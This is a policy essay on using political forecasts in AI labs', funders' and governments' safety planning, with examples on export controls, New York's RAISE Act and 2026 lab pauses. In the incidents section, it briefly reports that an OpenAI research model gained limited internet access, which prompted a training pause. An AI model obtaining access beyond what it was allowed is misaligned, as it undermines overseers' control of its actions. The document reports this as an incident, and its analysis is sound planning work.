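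Publishing a forecast openly can change the event. Suppose a state legislature has a 70% chance of passing an AI bill if nobody publishes a forecast, and that opponents work harder the more likely it looks. Every ten points in the published forecast $f$ lowers the real chance by four points, so the chance is $0.7 - 0.4f$. A forecaster who publishes 70% brings the chance down to 42% and turns out to be badly wrong. The forecast that remains correct after publication is the one where

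$$f = 0.7 - 0.4f, \quad \text{which gives } f = 0.5$$

The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published forecast can account for the public's reaction to it and still be accurate, as long as that reaction has no sudden jumps. In practice nobody knows how large the reaction will be, so it is simpler to hold back forecasts of events that readers could influence until the matter is settled. A government office has even more reason to do this, because people would read its forecast of its own department's rule as an announcement.

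Funders have a problem with independence. They tend to choose grantees who see the world as they do, so asking ten grantees for a forecast may produce much the same opinion ten times. If the errors of $n$ forecasters all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as good as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.6, ten grantees are worth about 1.6 independent people, and a hundred are worth less than 1.7. A funder would learn more from three people who have never applied for its money.

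A funder's financial interests can bias its outlook too. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding, about $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies listing their shares. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, so Redwood's future funding may depend partly on how investors value AI companies. This doesn't show that anyone shaded a judgment, but it is a reason for such a funder to buy its forecasts of AI regulation from people whose income doesn't depend on AI share prices.

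### Designing the unit

Each forecast first needs a named senior customer, ideally one who also controls money, as one of the American interviewees advised. Because senior supporters leave, the unit also needs a written mandate and its own budget line, both lasting at least as long as the longest decision it informs. The institution should put one person in charge and judge them by whether people used the forecasts. The total number of forecasts is a poor measure, because the American market and the RAND initiative each collected about 200,000 and closed anyway.

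The owner shouldn't report to the head of government affairs. The unit can record the lobbyists' own probabilities and what they have heard, but someone else should decide on the final number. A chief operating officer or finance director is a sensible boss, since they have to deal with the consequences of mistakes in either direction.

A forecast should come with about half a page of explanation that covers who made it, what information they lacked, the best argument against their view and what would change the probability. The RAND initiative collected 183,752 written rationales, far more than any official could read. An AI model can now summarise that many in minutes, but a person should check that the summary includes dissenting views. One official whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed wanted percentages rounded to the nearest 5, to avoid overstating the method's precision. That works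 for most questions but not for rare shocks, where rounding turns 2% into zero.

The unit should keep a scorecard that records its accuracy, with Brier scores for the unit as a whole and a comparison with the base rate. Individuals should see their own scores, but managers should leave them out of pay reviews, because people who fear for their pay will avoid hard questions. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* describes a small staff tournament that recognised the best rationale as well as the best accuracy, which gives people a reason to explain their reasoning.

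The other part is a log of decisions. For each forecast, it lists the customer, the probability that would have changed their decision, the probability they received and what they did. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a similar review of how forecasts influenced decisions. Unlike the accuracy record, the log can show within six months that customers are ignoring the forecasts.

Forecasts should arrive while the customer can still act on them. For the Malaysian lease, the unit should send a draft in January and a final number a few days before the 1 March deadline. Ciocca and colleagues also suggest fixed publication times, so that officials know when to expect an update. The unit can do both by sending a short page of changes each month and a fuller note before each decision.

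A forecasting unit needs more than one kind of forecaster. Staff know what the institution is planning and can question the person who requested the forecast. Retained analysts may know how an official thinks, and an outside crowd is less likely to share the office's assumptions. AI systems can check every question each week. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a small unit may soon not need a specialised system. Human superforecasters are slower and cost more, so it makes sense to save them for the two or three decisions a year that are very hard to reverse.

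### A lab, a funder and a government office

These sizes are rough guesses for an institution starting from nothing.

| | AI developer | Funder | Government office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core staff | Two full-time, plus a lawyer one day a week | One person, half-time | Six to eight |
| Senior customer | Head of compute, general counsel or head of safety research | Head of grants | A minister's or agency head's chief adviser |
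| Outside help | One retained political-risk analyst | Eight paid forecasters who hold no grants | Allied governments and academics |
| Crowd | 20 to 30 staff in a private, anonymous poll | None | Several hundred officials across departments |
| Rhythm | Monthly, and before large contracts | Before each grant round | Weekly, and before briefings |
| What outsiders see | A hash in January, the forecasts in December | Questions, forecasts and scores | Scores on unclassified questions |

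The lab's two people should have different backgrounds, for example one from export-control law and one from forecasting. Weekly forecasts from a commercial AI system would cost little next to their salaries. The two will hear about unreleased models and contracts, so they need rules on what they may type into an outside system. They should also be allowed to take a forecast straight to the chief executive if a manager tries to suppress it.

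A funder can do much of this cheaply. Paying eight outside forecasters $100 an hour for ten hours each before each of two annual grant rounds costs $16,000 a year. The funder should mostly ask them whether a law or rule will last as long as a proposed grant. Funders have fewer secrets than labs, so they can publish nearly everything once each round is over, which lets applicants see the assumptions behind a refusal.

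British job adverts give some idea of the government office's cost and structure. The Joint Intelligence Organisation's *Principal Intelligence Analyst, Science & Technology* (2026) offered £62,988 to £68,558, so six people at that grade would cost about £380,000 to £410,000 a year before pensions and overheads. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for someone to lead three teams, on situational awareness, risk analysis and assessment. The risk team's main product, an AI Risk Matrix for use across government, gives the teams an established route to other departments and could include forecasts with dates and probabilities.

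A government office also has to decide what to classify. Of the 18 people who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion, nine preferred an unclassified platform, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only a classified one. An unclassified poll is easier to join and to share with allies, and all the interviewees supported including allies. Questions about the government's own unannounced rules belong in a small classified group. The office should also employ an editor to turn officials' requests into scorable questions, and let officials submit new requests at any time.

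Whoever pays for one of these units should agree at the start on what counts as failure. A reasonable test is four quarters in a row in which no customer can name a decision that a forecast changed, delayed or made them more willing to take. If that happens, the institution should change the customers or the questions, and close the unit if another year has the same result.

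## Using political forecasts in technical safety planning

A technical safety plan sets out how a developer will test a model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and decide when to release it. Many of the plan's assumptions about the future are political, but they are easy to miss because they look like routine office details, such as who may log in to a model.

### Planning assumptions that politics can break

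Here are six parts of a safety plan, each with an invented assumption and a sign that it is failing.

| Part of the plan | Planning assumption | Indicator that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The safety team can rent chips in Malaysia throughout 2027 | Commerce has licensed no shipment there by 28 February |
| Time before release | The company alone decides how long testing lasts | A committee of Congress schedules a vote on a bill that lets an agency block models |
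| Duties to test and report | New York's 72-hour rule applies from 1 January 2027 | A court sets a date to hear a request to suspend it |
| Outside evaluators | The lab's present evaluators will satisfy the law | A leading bill requires evaluators to hold a government licence |
| Security | The lab's protection of its model weights meets federal rules | Commerce proposes a rule on where and how developers store weights |
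| Foreign researchers | Colleagues in London can test the newest models | Washington restricts foreign access to any American developer's model |

These indicators draw on real events and proposals. A draft Senate bill would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's chief executive wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test frontier models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The Diffusion Rule covered some model weights before the administration dropped it.

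An indicator is useful only if it appears before the damage. The last one in the table would have appeared only with the June order against Anthropic, too late for Anthropic's partners abroad, though it gave the partners of other labs a warning. When the first sign is likely to be the shock itself, the team needs a fallback ready beforehand, such as a second developer's model that the London researchers can run their tests on.

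Funders and governments make similar assumptions in their plans. A grant that pays British researchers to test American models depends on American export policy, even if neither the funder nor the grantee has ever dealt with the Commerce Department.

### Incidents, lawsuits and pauses in 2026

Safety incidents also change politics. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California served a subpoena about ten weeks later (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*) and sued seven weeks after that.

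Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be about $400,000 if each of the more than 80 incidents in the complaint counted as one, or $5 billion if each of a million misled people did.

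A testing team has more reason to worry about the court orders, because a judge could decide how it runs its experiments. The complaint also contrasts the 80 incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators with the 27 it had disclosed publicly. Any lab that keeps separate counts for its engineers, its lawyers and the public now has a reason to merge them. Boone quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major lab has identified. If OpenAI is right, the other labs should raise their estimates of the chance that they will be sued.

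In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, also confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, among other subjects.

Meanwhile, developers changed their own schedules. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, according to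 *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Labs' voluntary practices can also shape what governments ask for. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Later that month President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says the accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. A testing team that builds a good process for working with evaluators may therefore be shaping a future legal requirement.

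Anthropic's delay may matter more for plans that depend on the company's commercial position than for plans that depend on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, modelled how long the delay would postpone those capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the team thinks is slightly too low. The figure is small because research continues while pretraining is delayed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he was writing about commercial position, so both assessments can be right.

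Anthropic's testers and outside evaluators can therefore postpone their work on the next Claude model by six weeks, but they shouldn't postpone their deadline for being ready for dangerous capabilities in general.

The project also estimated the effect of a *waiting period*, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days. Lifland reports that keeping to this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The ranges around these medians are very wide, and the estimates come from people who favour a pause in AI research. Still, a safety team could use them to judge which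 proposal in Congress would give it more time.

### When a probability justifies preparing

A forecast of a shock should lead to preparation when the expected saving is larger than the cost. Let $p$ be the chance of the shock, $L$ the loss if the institution is unprepared, $C$ the cost of preparing and $r$ the share of the loss that preparation avoids. An institution that does nothing expects to lose $pL$. One that prepares pays $C$ for certain and still expects to lose $p(1-r)L$. Preparing is cheaper when

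$$C + p(1-r)L < pL, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{C}{r \times L}$$

Suppose a lab runs its safety tests on chips in Malaysia. If a new rule cut off access, unfinished tests would delay a launch and cost $20 million. A backup contract in the United States costs $2 million and would avoid half the loss. The threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 20), or 20%. (It matches the threshold for the Malaysian lease only by coincidence.)

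The value of buying the backup depends on whether the chance is 20% or 40%, a difference that an interviewee in the study of the US intelligence market said doesn't matter to most high-stakes choices. On average, the lab gains nothing by buying the backup at 20%, but gains $2 million at 40%, because it spends $2 million to avoid $4 million of expected losses.

The interviewee is right about many other decisions. With the same loss and the same $r$, the difference between 20% and 40% affects the choice only if the backup costs between $2 million and $4 million. A $500,000 backup is worth buying at either probability, and a $6 million one at neither. Small errors near the threshold are also cheap. The expected cost of the wrong choice is

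$$\left|\,p - \frac{C}{rL}\right| \times rL$$

so a lab that skips the $2 million backup when the true chance is 22% gives up only $200,000 on average. Forecasters should therefore stop refining an estimate once it is clearly on one side of the threshold, or so close that either choice is fine.

Whether a lab needs to act on a forecast also depends on how much notice a new rule gives. With 90 days' notice, which the November chip rule gave for pending sales, a lab that needs 60 days to arrange a backup can wait for the rule to appear, but one that needs six months has to act on a forecast.

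The rule suits losses that an institution can estimate in money and survive. A company shouldn't use it to decide whether to test a model for dangerous abilities at all, because most of the harm from skipping those tests would fall on people outside the company.

### A testing team and New York's RAISE Act

In December 2026, a testing team at a large developer has to decide how to prepare for the RAISE Act, which Congress or a court might overturn. From 1 January, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports about their models and report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

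New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The attorney general announced an AI unit on 17 November, and a new state office has opened the register that large developers must join by 1 January, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

The duties could disappear in two main ways. The Justice Department could challenge the Act in court under President Trump's December 2025 executive order, or Congress could override it. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer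 Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan described in September combined an override with a legal duty of care for AI companies.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). They are unlikely to pass an override that puts nothing in place of the state laws, so the useful question is whether the new law will contain its own reporting duties if Congress does override them.

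Suppose the lab's forecasters give a 20% chance of an override by the end of 2027, and a 90% chance that any override would include such duties. They also give an 8% chance that a court suspends the Act while Congress does nothing. That gives a 72% chance that New York's law stands, an 18% chance that federal duties replace it, and a 10% chance that neither applies. The forecasters then estimate how likely the lab is to need each piece of work in each case. All the numbers are invented.

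| Work | Needed if New York's law stands (72%) | Needed if federal duties replace it (18%) | Needed if neither applies (10%) | Overall | Cost ÷ saving = threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One incident log, and a rota of people who can classify an incident within a day | 100% | 90% | 50% | 93% | $200,000 ÷ $1 million = 20% | Do now |
| Test results written up for the system card | 100% | 80% | 50% | 91% | $100,000 ÷ $400,000 = 25% | Do now |
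| Software that files New York's reports automatically | 100% | 10% | 0% | 74% | $270,000 ÷ $300,000 = 90% | Postpone |
| A full file of evidence for federal audits | 0% | 70% | 0% | 13% | $500,000 ÷ $1.5 million = 33% | Postpone |

The "saving" is $r \times L$, the loss that the work would avoid if the lab turned out to need it.

The incident log is useful in nearly every case. If a court suspended only New York's law, California would still require reports, within 24 hours if somebody may be about to die, according to DWT. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York could also pass its reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. If a lab describes one incident differently to two states, somebody will probably compare the versions.

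A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model and its tests. Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explains that a card containing the required information satisfies the act's transparency duty. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they justify the redactions and keep records. Testers can therefore write up their results for a document the developer would probably publish anyway.

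The filing software can wait because a person can fill in a few forms by hand. New York's office can also approve federal laws or guidance as alternatives to its own rules, according to Davis Polk, so the forms may change even if nobody overrides the Act.

If $q$ is the chance of an override, the chance that the lab will need the audit file is $q \times 0.9 \times 0.7$, which passes the 33% threshold when $q$ reaches about 53%. The team can set the file aside until the forecasters' estimate of $q$ reaches that level, perhaps after a bill passes one chamber.

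Some work needs no forecast. Registration costs almost nothing and is due in less than four weeks, so the lab should register. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's governor has suggested the state could require a "kill switch". If the safety team thinks it needs a quicker way to shut a model down, it should build one whether or not the state requires it.

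Funders can use published conditional forecasts similarly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much cybercrime loss the FBI would record in 2031 under slow and rapid AI progress. The median forecast was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Both forecasts are more than double the 2025 figure, so a funder can support work against online fraud without first predicting how fast AI will improve.

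### Scenario exercises and stated triggers

A scenario exercise tests whether people could carry out a plan under pressure. For example, the organiser tells the testing team that it is Friday afternoon and the US government has just barred foreign nationals from the lab's newest model. The team has to work out which colleagues lose access, which tests stop and who may tell the outside evaluators. An hour later the organiser adds that a launch is due in ten days. The most useful result is usually finding a decision that nobody in the room had the authority to make, and someone should be given that authority the following week.

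Larger exercises can include forecasts. For their 2023 workshop, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute built four scenarios for 2030 and asked experts which developments would lead to each. They then matched the most important developments with possible government policies and wrote questions about them. One was how many developers would, by 2030, have trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the first AI system to transform society. Forecasters put the chance of more than ten at 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards hardware. So few people answered each question that the 17-point gap could be mostly noise, but the method gives planners the estimate they need of how much a policy would change the outcome.

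A stated trigger is a promise to take a specific action once a specific condition is met. Developers use triggers in their safety frameworks, the published documents that describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities. A typical trigger commits the developer to strengthen security or delay a release if a model gets a certain result on a test.

Amodei said Anthropic could extend its six-week delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This condition has a date and an action, but outsiders can't tell what would satisfy the company. A stronger version would name the security tests Anthropic has to pass and who will judge them. Without those details, an evaluator planning for 2027 can only forecast a public event, such as whether Anthropic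 will announce by 31 January that pretraining has begun.

A waiting period is easier to check because it depends mainly on dates. But someone still has to decide which models are new enough to count, and Lifland thinks disputes over whether to block a model are currently unavoidable.

New York's law may make developers more cautious about what they promise. Once a large developer has to follow its published framework, the state can enforce the precise triggers in it, so lawyers may prefer vague wording. A lab can deal with this by publishing the triggers it is sure it can meet and keeping a stricter set for internal use.

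Political events can be triggers too. A plan might require the head of compute to buy the backup contract within two weeks if the chance of losing the Malaysian chips passes 20%. These triggers should change how a lab does its safety work, such as where it runs tests or which forms it fills in. They shouldn't lower the standard a model has to meet before release.

### Scenarios published by developers

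Anthropic, which published scenarios for 2028 in May 2026, has a stake in the policies that such scenarios bear on. In his autumn essays, Amodei called for maintaining export controls on China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Karpf, a critic of the company, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Karpf's view, was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation gets it accused of hype and regulatory capture.

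A company's stake in the policy doesn't make its scenarios wrong, and people inside a leading lab may know things that outsiders don't. But a set of scenarios can also sway readers by leaving out some futures. A reader should check whether the set includes a 2028 in which export controls hold and an American company still causes a disaster, and one in which the controls fail without much harm. If either is missing, the reader can write it and give all the scenarios to forecasters who have no connection with the company.

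Non-profits also have stakes. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The project's estimate that Anthropic's delay gains two or three days supports its case for stronger measures. It added that its model probably understated the time gained a little, which is a good sign because it slightly weakens the project's own argument.

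### Objections

The action threshold can look more precise than it is. In the Malaysian example, suppose the loss could be anywhere from $10 million to $30 million and preparation might avoid between 30% and 70% of it. The threshold could then fall anywhere from about 10% to 67%, so a forecast of 40% wouldn't show whether to prepare. The loss is often the weaker estimate, and institutions put far less effort into it than into the probability. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for severe AI risks. A lab could do this on a small scale by asking its finance, legal and testing staff to price the same written scenario separately. If their estimates differ by a factor of five, the lab should resolve the difference before it pays for a better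 forecast.

A lab that is campaigning for a federal override may start to plan as though it had won, even if nobody lies. Suppose its lobbyists persuade everyone that an override has a 60% chance of passing and, if passed, only a 10% chance of including reporting duties. The chance that the lab needs an incident log then falls from 93% to 68%, still far above the 20% threshold. This kind of optimism is fairly unlikely to change decisions about work that pays off in several futures, but it can change decisions about work whose threshold is close to the forecast. Having someone outside government affairs own the forecast helps protect those decisions.

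A harder objection is that forecasting a race can help cause one. Suppose two labs will each cut testing time if they think the other is more likely than not to do the same. If a respected forecaster puts the chance of cuts at 80%, both labs will cut, and if the forecaster puts it at 10%, neither will. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, so a record of accuracy can't show which one the forecaster should have published.

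Conditional forecasts help to some extent. Asking "How likely is the other lab to cut its testing if we publicly keep ours?" draws attention to something the first lab controls. Letting outside evaluators confirm that the testing happened also gives a rival less reason to assume the worst. Amodei similarly argues that good practice at one company pushes others to copy it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails after Anthropic announced its delay. However, supporting rules is much easier than delaying one's own model. This objection doesn't yet have a good answer between governments, which can't easily inspect each other's labs.

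The last objection is that this planning takes time from technical work, but testers don't have to do the political forecasting themselves. In the RAISE Act example, they estimate only what each task would cost and how much it would save, and the forecasters do the rest. This lets the lab put off $770,000 of work that it may never need. A limit of an hour or two a month for each tester, apart from the occasional exercise, is probably enough. If a team regularly exceeds it, the forecasters are asking about too many decisions.
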